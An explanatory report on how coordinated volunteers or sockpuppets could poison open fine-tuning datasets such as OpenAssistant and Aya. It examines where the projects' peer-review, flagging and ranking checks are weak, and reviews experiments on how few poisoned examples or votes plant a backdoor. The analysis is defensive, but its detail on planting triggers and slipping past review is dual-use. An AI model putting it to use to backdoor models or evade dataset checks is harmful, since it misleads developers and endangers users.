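# Defending open community fine-tuning datasets against coordinated poisoning

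## What are open community fine-tuning datasets, and what does it mean to poison one?

An open community fine-tuning dataset is a collection of example conversations that volunteers write or rate, and that anyone may download and use to shape how a language model answers. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a passage convincingly but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training, on a far smaller set of examples, that teaches the model to answer.

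The simplest kind of example pairs an instruction with a response. The instruction might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why leaves turn red in autumn", and the response a short, friendly paragraph about the green pigment that breaks down as the days shorten. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make this response more probable after this instruction. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns particular answers and also general habits, such as keeping to the question and refusing some requests.

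Preference data instead records which of two answers to a question a person thinks is better. Given two accounts of the red leaves, one clear and one correct but thick with chemistry, a person might choose the clear one. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers commonly combine the two kinds of data. They fine-tune a model on the written examples, then train a second model, the reward model, on the rankings so that it scores answers roughly as people would. Finally, they train the first model to give answers that score well. Volunteers can therefore influence the finished model's behaviour just by ranking answers.

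Human feedback of this sort costs a lot to gather, and companies often keep theirs private. Volunteer projects grew up to fill the gap.

### Where outsiders can write, rate or edit

OpenAssistant built its dataset from scratch with more than 13,500 volunteers, and published 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. Through a website, a volunteer could write an opening question, continue a conversation in the user's role, or write the assistant's reply. The same volunteer could label other people's messages for spam and quality, and rank competing replies. An outsider could therefore write both halves of a training pair and help judge everyone else's. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users contributed a significant part of the dataset, and that some people may have used automated tools to enter text.

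Aya, a multilingual project, also let contributors edit existing pairs. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Contributors wrote 138,844 of them from scratch. The other 65,270 are edited versions of existing pairs, two thirds of which were themselves contributions to Aya. A language needed only 50 contributions to enter the published dataset, so a few people could account for most of what a model learns from the dataset in the smallest languages. Both projects checked submissions, mainly by having volunteers review each other's work.

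Other datasets consist of chats that people had with a chatbot for their own purposes and then shared or donated. ShareGPT is the best known, and WildChat is another. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which catalogued 129 public collections, classes ShareGPT as the work of end users and retained 181,577 of its prompts for analysis. In these datasets, the outsider writes the user's side of the conversation and decides which conversation to share. A language model writes the replies, but they depend on what the user asks for. Other volunteers don't rate or edit the chats as part of sharing, so any cleaning is left to whoever compiles them.

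Curators also merge existing datasets into larger ones. The Aya project combined its volunteers' pairs with 44 older datasets recast as instructions and 19 machine-translated ones to make the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples. Outsiders usually can't add to a merged dataset directly, but they can influence it by contributing to its sources. Judging from the description in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of how to audit fine-tuned models, the Tulu 3 mixture contains the Aya data and WildChat conversations alongside mathematics and code. Someone who contributed to Aya may therefore have influenced models whose developers never looked at Aya's website.

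Templates offer a less obvious way to poison a dataset. Fluent speakers wrote templates for the Aya Collection to recast the older datasets, and a program filled each template with thousands of records, so one contributor's wording can recur across a whole dataset. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, describes the general situation as "an unverified data supply chain", in which developers take fine-tuning data from public repositories or outside vendors.

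### What poisoning means

Poisoning a dataset means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Official definitions can be broader. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) also includes data that makes a model leak other parts of its training set, or that defeats later attempts to make it forget something. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself and gives the victim a finished model. Volunteers on a dataset project can only poison the data, because they have no part in the training run and may not know who will carry it out.

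Suppose some pranksters join a volunteer project and contribute examples in which the user mentions marmalade and the assistant replies with a limerick. A model fine-tuned on the resulting dataset might discuss tax, football and jam in plain prose but write limericks when the word "marmalade" appears. This is a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in this case the word "marmalade". If testers ask the model a hundred questions about marmalade and get ninety limericks, the attack success rate is 90 percent.

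Researchers usually also report how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and how often it does so when the input contains something that merely resembles the trigger, such as "lemonade" when the trigger is "marmalade". Both figures indicate how hard the backdoor would be to find by accident. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. A model that scores high on both will pass an ordinary evaluation, because evaluators have no reason to include the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is a style of sentence or a whole subject, such as politics, rather than a word.

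A hostile volunteer could do more than write bad examples. In a dataset with rankings, a group could vote up the wrong answers without changing any messages. It could also get good messages removed. In OpenAssistant, spam flags from several users removed a message automatically. Fendley and colleagues point out that almost all the research concerns text that attackers insert or substitute, and that poisoning by deletion has had little study. This gap matters for projects that let volunteers vote on what stays.

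Instead of a backdoor, attackers may want a general slant with no trigger. The pranksters, for example, might prefer a model that recommends marmalade to anybody who asks about breakfast. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) calls this "topic steering" and gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who fills the web with pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer, until a model repeats the claim to people asking about treatment. Attackers may also just want to damage quality, by adding enough wrong or garbled answers that every model trained on the dataset gets worse.

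Each of these goals has to be detected differently. Damage to quality should lower ordinary test scores, at least if there is a lot of it. Anyone who asks about the right subject can see a slant, but it is hard to prove. Volunteers are not a representative sample, and a few enthusiasts can tilt a dataset without meaning any harm. Kilcher and colleagues raise this worry about their most active contributors. On a contested subject, there may also be no agreed answer to measure the tilt against. A backdoor is hard to find because someone has to hit on the trigger, but once it is found, there is little doubt that something is wrong.

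### Who might coordinate, and why

Coordinated poisoning spreads the work over several accounts, and one person may run them all. An extra account whose owner hides the connection is called a sockpuppet. A system that counts accounts treats ten sockpuppets as ten people, but because they share an owner, they may also share a writing style or a daily timetable.

A recruited group is made up of real people, each with one genuine account, who might organise in a chat channel or answer an advertisement. A check on identity would pass every member, so only the pattern of what they do together is suspicious. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, warns that annotators in paid labelling work can agree among themselves to bias part of a dataset. Hershkovitz suggests that 3 to 5 percent of annotators acting together could change a model's behaviour, but extrapolates this figure from research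 on paid crowd workers and on tampered labels rather than measuring it on a volunteer dataset.

A trusted insider may be able to poison a dataset without a crowd. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete a single message, or everything a user had sent, at their own discretion. A moderator who wanted to help a poisoning campaign could leave its contributions in place and remove objections to them. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders who act on their own grievances from those recruited by an outside party, and thinks the recruits are more likely to plant something subtle and lasting. In a volunteer project, a long-standing contributor with thousands of accepted messages also has much of an insider's influence, even without being a moderator.

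In Hershkovitz's list of motives, which covers AI systems in general, states seek political influence, companies sabotage rivals, criminals want money, activists want to make a point, and some people are simply curious. Most of these motives could also apply to community datasets. A firm might want assistants to favour its product, and a political movement might care about a language with few contributors, where one dataset has a lot of influence. These examples are based on who would benefit, not on anyone having been caught.

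### The record of real attacks

A brief search found no confirmed public case of a group poisoning a community fine-tuning dataset, though such cases may exist.

Accounts of data poisoning often open with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which differs from an open fine-tuning dataset because it didn't involve data that other people would download. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it, and in March 2016 users had it posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Microsoft described a "coordinated attack", and users did coordinate. But some of the worst messages aren't evidence that Tay learned from them, because Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to repeat (CNN, 2016).

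Tay is one of four cases that Hershkovitz presents as prominent real-world examples. Two of the others are demonstrations by researchers, one on web-scale datasets and one on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth most resembles the threat to community datasets. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. This was a sustained campaign against a volunteer project whose text is used to train language models. The link count shows that the attempt was made, but not how much any model learned from it in training, since a chatbot can also look up a page when it answers. Wikipedia also differs from the datasets discussed here because it is a source for pretraining, not a fine-tuning dataset.

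Some malicious datasets on hubs, the sites from which people download datasets and models, attack the computer that opens them but don't affect the behaviour of models trained on their contents. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* describes a research project that monitored more than 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face, the largest hub, and found nine with malicious loading scripts. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents used a malicious dataset to gain access to Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

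A few less rigorous reports come closer to the subject. In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), a personal blog post, the writer claims to have uploaded a coding dataset with 50 backdoored rows out of 1,050, which gathered 2,400 downloads over six months before the writer reported it. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the original page is gone. The writer also says that the hub's standard software runs a dataset's own code by default, but trackr.live dates the complete removal of that feature to July 2025, three months before the supposed upload. Even if the story is true, it concerns one person's own dataset, with no volunteers to deceive, and the writer does not know whether anyone trained a model on it. Lakera, a security company, describes hidden instructions in public code that left a backdoor in a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, but this report is also unconfirmed and involves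 code repositories. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a covert trade in planting false data in large models, but it doesn't mention a community dataset either.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against crude sabotage than against backdoors. People would probably have noticed crude sabotage, and some unwanted material did get submitted, since OpenAssistant published a separate file of messages it had filtered out as spam. A successful backdoor would go unnoticed because the model would still behave normally for nearly everyone. It is also possible that few people have tried.

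Experiments don't yet show how easily an attacker could poison a community dataset. Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker can already change a fixed number of training examples, and test what happens to the model. For text from the public web, they cite earlier work showing that outsiders can make such changes. For fine-tuning data, they write that the practical feasibility of an attack is "less well studied", and they consider outside contractors whom an attacker might infiltrate. Volunteer projects are presumably easier to join than a contractor's workforce, but a volunteer's contribution then has to get past other volunteers, and the experiments don't include that step.

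## How do existing community datasets check what contributors send?

Community datasets mostly rely on volunteers to check one another's work. OpenAssistant and Aya have both described in detail how they organised this. OpenAssistant has now ended. It collected its first release up to April 2023, and LAION, which hosts its code, describes *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, with 135,174 messages, as the final published dataset. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, found that such projects still use community annotation to improve their data, especially in languages where they need native speakers.

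### One question's route through OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees. Each tree started with one question and branched wherever several people replied to the same message. OpenAssistant's page for the first release shows part of a tree that starts with "Why can't we divide by 0?" and has two competing answers. Under one of them, the user complains that math is confusing and brings up irrational numbers.

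Volunteers liked writing opening questions and sent in far more than the project could use, so the platform chose some at random and kept no more than 100 conversation trees growing at a time. (Kilcher and colleagues published this limit and the other settings below, which changed during collection.) In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were single questions still waiting to be chosen. Random selection would have reduced the effect of a flood of hostile questions, but it didn't apply to replies.

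Three volunteers also reviewed the question. They marked whether it was spam or broke the guidelines, for example by containing hate speech or personal details, and rated qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The question needed a score of 0.6 to pass. If the score is the share of reviewers who approved, two out of three were enough. Kilcher and colleagues say this review came after the lottery, but the dataset's page lists questions that had passed review and were still waiting to be drawn, so review must sometimes have come first.

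Other volunteers then wrote replies, some as the assistant and some as the user. Each reply went to three reviewers and had to meet the same threshold. For replies written as the user, the platform prompted reviewers for the full set of labels only about one time in ten.

When a message had competing assistant replies, three more volunteers ranked them. The platform merged their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares the replies in pairs. The method accepts the pairwise results in order, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Under the published settings a message could have only two replies, so the method amounted to a majority vote among the three volunteers.

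Kilcher and colleagues used these votes to train the reward model. They also fine-tuned a model on only the top-ranked conversations, so the votes also determined which text that model learned from.

A tree was complete when it had all its messages, normally about nine, and moderation had finished. Only 10,968 trees got this far. The main training file leaves out spam and deleted messages and contains 10,364 trees. A larger file also includes trees that the platform abandoned for low quality and trees that moderators halted. Kilcher and colleagues recommend the completed trees for most purposes and suggest adding incomplete ones if a developer needs more data. A developer who added incomplete trees from the larger file without filtering them would bring back some of what the checks had stopped.

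### Points, the Trollboard and deletion

OpenAssistant also tried to reward good work. Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They received many of the points for an assistant reply later, and only if other users ranked it highly and didn't mark it as spam. They could lose points if others voted it down.

The project automatically removed a message only after it received more than four red flags. Messages labelled as guideline violations, such as hate speech, went to human moderators, and users could also report messages directly. A leaderboard for moderators, the Trollboard, ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, which helped a few moderators decide which of thousands of accounts to check first. The project also searched for signs of text pasted from ChatGPT, such as the phrase "as a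 large language model", and it banned people who submitted such text and deleted their contributions.

Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but don't report how many troublemakers it found. They assessed moderation as a whole by scoring 74,781 messages with a program that rates toxic language. The 3,422 deleted messages averaged 1.39 percent on the scale for sexually explicit content, against 0.18 percent for the messages that stayed, and the other scales showed the same pattern. Moderators and reviewers were therefore removing the more offensive material. Most deleted messages still scored low, and a common reason for deletion was that the writer had chosen the wrong language tag. These results don't show whether the checks would have caught a polite, fluent message with a harmful purpose.

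### Aya's ratings and what they decided

Aya's volunteers first signed in with a Discord account. The project added Google sign-in after finding that few people used Discord in some countries. Volunteers chose their languages from a list and took no test. They could then write a new pair, rate and edit an existing pair, or judge somebody else's edit.

Before editing a pair, volunteers gave it a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up, which Singh and colleagues call the approval ratio, was about 0.81 for pairs that Aya's volunteers had written from scratch and about 0.50 for xP3, an older collection that the project also put up for review. Reviewers scored each edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better), and they could see the editor's name.

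Halfway through, the project combined these judgements into an Aya Score for its leaderboard. Each edit was worth the contributor's average mark minus 3, or nothing if the average was 3 or below. Each new pair was worth the contributor's approval ratio. Someone with 100 edits averaging 4 and 200 new pairs with 90 percent approval would score 280, with 100 from the edits and 180 from the new pairs. Answers became noticeably longer after the score appeared, as the project had wanted. Reviewers also tended to approve longer pairs, though the correlation was weak, at 0.27. Longer answers may have been better, but padding could also have helped poor answers get approved.

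The score determined a contributor's place on the leaderboard but not what went into the dataset. Aya published every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch in languages with enough contributions, and every edit that changed at least five characters. A thumbs down didn't keep a pair out, and if a volunteer corrected a bad pair, the release included both the correction and the original. The project did check samples before release, and its organisers examined the templates that volunteers proposed for the larger Aya Collection. But peer review at Aya mostly measured and encouraged quality, whereas at OpenAssistant it could block a message.

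One contributor could repeat the same fault across many examples, even by honest mistake. Singh and colleagues found that a contributor with 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Arabic had misunderstood the format, entering a passage of text and its continuation instead of a question and an answer. They cite this as a reason for introducing systematic review, and concede that some examples in the wrong format probably reached the final dataset.

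### A few people did much of the work

In both projects, the checks depended on having enough people to do them. OpenAssistant relied on a few very active users and had very little material in some languages. Its first release had 72 messages in Persian and 19 in Slovak.

Aya had 2,997 registered users, but the median language had only 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, a single person wrote all the new pairs and made all the edits, so the peer editing Aya relied on couldn't happen. The number of contributions in a language didn't predict how concentrated the work was. Malagasy had the most contributions, at 14,597, and its work was among the most evenly shared.

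The average Aya contributor was active on five days, which gave other volunteers little time to get to know them. Aya appointed 84 Language Ambassadors, native speakers who recruited contributors and looked for problems in their own language. They also ran regular sessions where volunteers worked together. An ambassador who met contributors this way might well notice five accounts that never attended, but not every language had an ambassador, and attendance was optional.

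### Stricter checks elsewhere

*The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), a community corpus for African languages, has stricter checks than Aya. At least one other contributor must approve every sentence, and a language expert examines a random 10 percent of the approved ones. If 20 planted sentences are approved, the expert has about an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one. But the expert checks grammar, register, spelling and cultural nuance, and a planted sentence could be faultless in all four. Contributors can also revise and resubmit a rejected sentence up to twice, which helps honest learners but gives an attacker more attempts.

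*BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions for testing models, recruited experts through identifiable research groups so that a known team was accountable for each question. This requirement would exclude most of the people who built OpenAssistant and Aya. The groups also hadn't finished reviewing each other's questions before the organisers tested models.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions that anyone could submit, didn't require reviewers to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. To compensate, the organisers invited the public to report errors after release and examined a sample of questions that students solved in full. Specialist answers in fine-tuning datasets also take expertise to check. A volunteer can quickly see that an explanation of a drug interaction is polite and well organised, but finding out whether it is true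 could take an hour.

### How the checks would fare against a coordinated group

Both projects built their checks for trolls, spam and careless work. Neither project's paper reports a test against a deliberate poisoner, so how well the checks would have worked against a coordinated group has to be inferred from the rules. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could submit unsafe data and that nobody can guarantee every entry was audited, but they consider the risk of poisoning low because of the amount of peer review. They add that nobody reported hateful or offensive material during eight months of collection. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because poisoned entries needn't be offensive and Aya's platform had no specific flag for reporting such material.

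OpenAssistant collects three reviews and three rankings on the assumption that the people giving them are independent. Kilcher and colleagues call the rankers independent but describe no check that different accounts belonged to different people. Accounts with one owner could therefore approve each other's replies whenever the platform assigned them. Random assignment would make this difficult in a busy language, where a group doing a fifth of all the reviewing would supply at least two of the three reviewers only about one time in ten. But in a language with a dozen active volunteers, a few accounts could make up most of the reviewers.

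Adding reviewers would help, but it would take more of people's time. Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape, collects more than 40 labels for each image, according to *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025). It also gives almost no weight to the 5 percent of users whose answers are least consistent. But judging a page of medical advice takes much longer than classifying a galaxy, which a volunteer can do in seconds. The weighting is also weak against coordinated groups, because accounts that always agree with each other may look very consistent.

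A careful group might not need to control any reviewers. A reviewer at OpenAssistant saw one message and the conversation leading up to it. If the message was a limerick answering a question about marmalade, the reviewer might reasonably approve it. The backdoor only becomes visible when someone compares the answers to forty marmalade questions and notices that they all rhyme, and neither project asked its reviewers to do this. Aya would have published the group's pairs even without reviewers' approval.

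Removing good work looks easier than getting bad work approved. OpenAssistant volunteers could label any message without waiting for an assignment, and five red flags deleted a reply. Every message below it in the tree was also deleted, because the conversation would make no sense without the missing reply. Five accounts could in principle have removed the answers they disliked. The project kept deleted messages, so moderators could have restored them, but only if they noticed the deletions.

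The Trollboard would have been of limited use against such a group. Accounts that rated each other well would have moved down the board, out of the moderators' sight, while a contributor whom the group voted down would have moved up. A moderator still made the decision at that point, and might have realised that the votes were unfair after reading that contributor's messages. Moderators could also delete everything a user had written, but only for accounts they had already identified, so the rest of the group would have stayed in place.

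If attackers had recruited a group in a private chat channel, its arrival would have looked much like an ordinary influx of newcomers to OpenAssistant. The project grew in bursts when YouTube videos mentioned it, and well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community brought in so many people that Spanish became its second most common language, with 43,061 messages. In a survey of 270 contributors, 41 percent had never worked on a community project before.

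### What outsiders can see after release

A developer who downloads one of these datasets may want to look for a poisoning campaign that the project missed. The dataset pages from OpenAssistant and Cohere For AI, the research group that ran Aya, list what each release records.

| Information about each entry | OpenAssistant, first release | Aya Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the writer's account | Yes | Yes |
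| Date | Yes | No |
| Number of reviews and the result | Yes | No |
| Ratings | Averages and counts | No |
| Who reviewed, rated or ranked it | No | No |
| Writer's demographic details | No | Yes, in a separate table |

With the account codes in either dataset, a developer can gather everything one account wrote, see how much of a language's data it supplied, and remove all of that account's work. A developer can also use OpenAssistant's dates to look for accounts that were active at the same times, and its separate file of rejected messages to see whose work often failed review.

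The missing reviewer codes matter most when looking for a coordinated group. Suppose the same two accounts approved forty messages by a third. The OpenAssistant release would show forty messages, each with three reviews and a positive result, just as it would if 120 different people had read them. Averaging also hides disagreement, because three lukewarm ratings can produce the same figure as two enthusiastic ones and an objection. Neither release includes login or network records, which might show that several accounts shared a computer. Publishing those records would expose volunteers' private information, so only the platform's operators could have checked them for shared computers, and only while they kept the records.

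## How many poisoned examples does a group need?

Experiments suggest that fifty to a few hundred written examples can plant a simple backdoor, and that this number hardly changes as the dataset grows. Results for poisoned ratings vary much more. A couple of hundred votes shifted one model's answers, while thousands of poisoned comparisons barely affected some others. These figures count only the examples that reach the training run.

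### The same 250 documents in small and large models

In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models got more text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). In separate runs, they trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

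The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random characters, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. They tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere in that range.

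The attack with 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on the 13-billion-parameter and 600-million-parameter models. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the larger model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smaller model's, about 20 times as large a share. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for the larger model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

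### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the case of a community dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the number of clean examples, with the clean examples ranging from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

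They give detailed figures for one of these models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. It also refused 93 percent of requests that contained something only resembling the trigger.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed that this model was poisoned. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama model got 95 right and the poisoned one got 75. A model fine-tuned the same way without poison got only 50, so a developer comparing the two fine-tuned models might have preferred the poisoned one.

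The researchers also fitted an equation to the Llama results. According to it, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the small size of the increase matters more than the exact figure.

They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. One backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and its success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. A backdoor for harmful requests took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. They couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how the service works. Wan and colleagues had already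 found in 2023 that about 100 examples could make a smaller model treat chosen phrases as negative.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The marmalade backdoor shows why extra clean data offers so little protection. Each poisoned example pushes the model's weights towards answering marmalade questions with limericks. An ordinary example about tax improves the model's answers about tax, but it does little to stop the limericks because it doesn't mention marmalade. Adding fifty thousand more examples like it would reduce the poisoned percentage and leave the backdoor almost intact.

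In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) offer much the same explanation for their results on ratings. They hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push in one direction, while the clean ones mostly push in unrelated directions. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues think may help offset the dilution.

This reasoning works less well for attacks that slant a model's answers on a common subject. If the pranksters wanted a model to recommend marmalade to anyone who asked about breakfast, their examples would compete with every honest answer about breakfast, and a larger dataset would contain more of those. The poisoned share of the breakfast answers should then matter, but Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors.

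Clean data can even make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the model showed none of the intended behaviour. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour appeared in 72 percent of its answers to prompts with the trigger. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and not all clean data produced it. But a project that tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

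### What makes an attack weaker

In their main fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues mixed the poison randomly with the clean data. When they put all of it at the beginning instead, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poison at the end of training worked with 100 examples but not with 20. It stopped working when the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights), as many developers do. The poison's position in the dataset matters little if a developer shuffles the data before training, because a group's examples are then spread through the whole run even if they were all submitted in one week.

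The learning rate also affects how many examples an attacker needs. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80 percent success after 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and after 90 at the lowest. Making the dataset a hundred times larger had a much smaller effect. Attackers who poison a public dataset can't know which settings its users will choose, so they would have to contribute enough examples to succeed under the less favourable ones.

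Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent. But the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, and chose the examples to counteract it. A developer who didn't know what a backdoor did would have to hope that ordinary training removed it. In a separate pretraining experiment, more training on ordinary text weakened a German backdoor only slowly.

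All of these backdoors made a model do something simple, such as produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, would take more examples. The largest model whose size they report has 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest models now in use.

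### Poisoning through votes and rankings

A volunteer who only votes can't choose the words a model is trained on. Hillel and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do by submitting prompts and voting on answers the model wrote. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The aim was to make the model treat an animal they had invented as real.

Before training, the model chose the false statement about this animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose the false statement in 51 or 65 percent, depending on the kind of prompt the attacker had used, and in 97 percent if the attacker could also write the answers.

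The number of poisoned votes again seemed to matter more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model preferred the false headline 34 percent of the time without poisoned votes and 73 percent of the time with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones.

But multiple-choice questions are an easy test for the attacker, because the model only has to pick one of two answers. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model usually answered from what it had learned earlier. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, only 16 percent of its answers repeated the false claim. Programming was an exception: after training with 200 poisoned votes out of 2,000, the model wrote code with a known security weakness in 60 percent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier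 than teaching it a new fact. The shift on multiple-choice questions was also much smaller, about 11 percent, when they switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way of training on preferences.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to test 22 models and gave the attacker more control. In one experiment, the attacker could change the text of preferred answers and poisoned about 4,800 of 160,800 preference pairs (3 percent) so that a trigger would make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't reliably safer.

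Results also varied widely within a single model. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points and mentions of Trump by 86. When only the trigger changed, the rise for Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points.

Another of their experiments is closer to a group voting for the wrong answers. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 3,098 pairs, 5 percent of a second dataset. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where most clean models scored between 50 and 65. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points.

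Fu and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned pairs. For Llama-3-8B, the curve they fitted implies that each additional 1,600 poisoned pairs made mentions of Tesla about four times as common. By the same curve, 160 pairs would have increased mentions by only about 15 percent, from a baseline of roughly six in 10,000 answers. So a number of examples that is more than enough to plant a backdoor through written data may have almost no effect in preference data. The researchers didn't vary the size of the dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether the count or the percentage of poisoned pairs mattered.

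In a direct comparison of the two training stages, mentions in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose by an average of 4 points when the poison was in the preference pairs and 86 points when it was in the written examples. In Llama-3-8B, the average rises were 43 and 95 points. A project like OpenAssistant is therefore probably at greater risk from people who write replies than from people who rank them. Its rule of merging three people's rankings would also make the rankings harder to poison. To decide 200 comparisons, a group would need two of the three votes on each, or at least 400 votes, and the platform would have to assign the group's members to the right messages.

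### How a group's share relates to its success

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about how gig workers and consumers could organise to influence the algorithms that affect them. They don't regard these people as attackers, but the mathematics is the same whatever the group's goal.

In their model, a company trains a classifier, which is a program that assigns labels, on data from many people. Members of a group agree to add the same signal to their data and to give it the same label. The signal corresponds to a trigger, and the label to the behaviour that an attacker wants. Hardt and colleagues proved a lower limit on the group's success, which Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate in clearer notation. For a classifier that learns its training data perfectly, it reduces to:

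S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × P₀(X) × Δ

- S is the share of test inputs that get the group's label once the signal is added. For a backdoor, this is the attack success rate.
- α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
- P₀(X) is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal.
- Δ (delta) measures the competition from other labels. It is the probability of the most likely label for data with the signal, judging from everyone else's data, minus the probability of the label the group wants. If more than one form of the signal exists, Δ is the largest such gap. It can't be more than 1.

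The full formula also accounts for a classifier that learns imperfectly, which lowers the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in August 2024.

Suppose 100 of the 69,614 assistant messages in OpenAssistant's first release had been the pranksters' limericks about marmalade. Their share, α, would be 0.14 percent, and (1 − α) / α would be about 695. Suppose also that seven honest answers were about marmalade, so P₀(X) was about 0.0001, and none was a limerick, so Δ was 1. The limit would be 1 − 695 × 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.93, so the pranksters could count on limericks in at least 93 percent of the model's answers about marmalade. With 70 honest marmalade answers, the guarantee would fall to about 30 percent. With 100 or more it would disappear, although the attack might still work.

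The size of the dataset doesn't affect this result. The 0.07 that separates 0.93 from 1 is the seven honest marmalade answers divided by the 100 poisoned ones, so a million more answers about other subjects wouldn't change it. This fits what Souly and colleagues found. Breakfast is different because a larger dataset would usually contain more honest answers about it.

The formula describes an idealised classifier, which is simpler than a chatbot that writes its own sentences. If no honest volunteer had mentioned marmalade, the formula would predict complete success from a single limerick. Real training takes more repetition than that, as the failure of 100 documents in pretraining shows.

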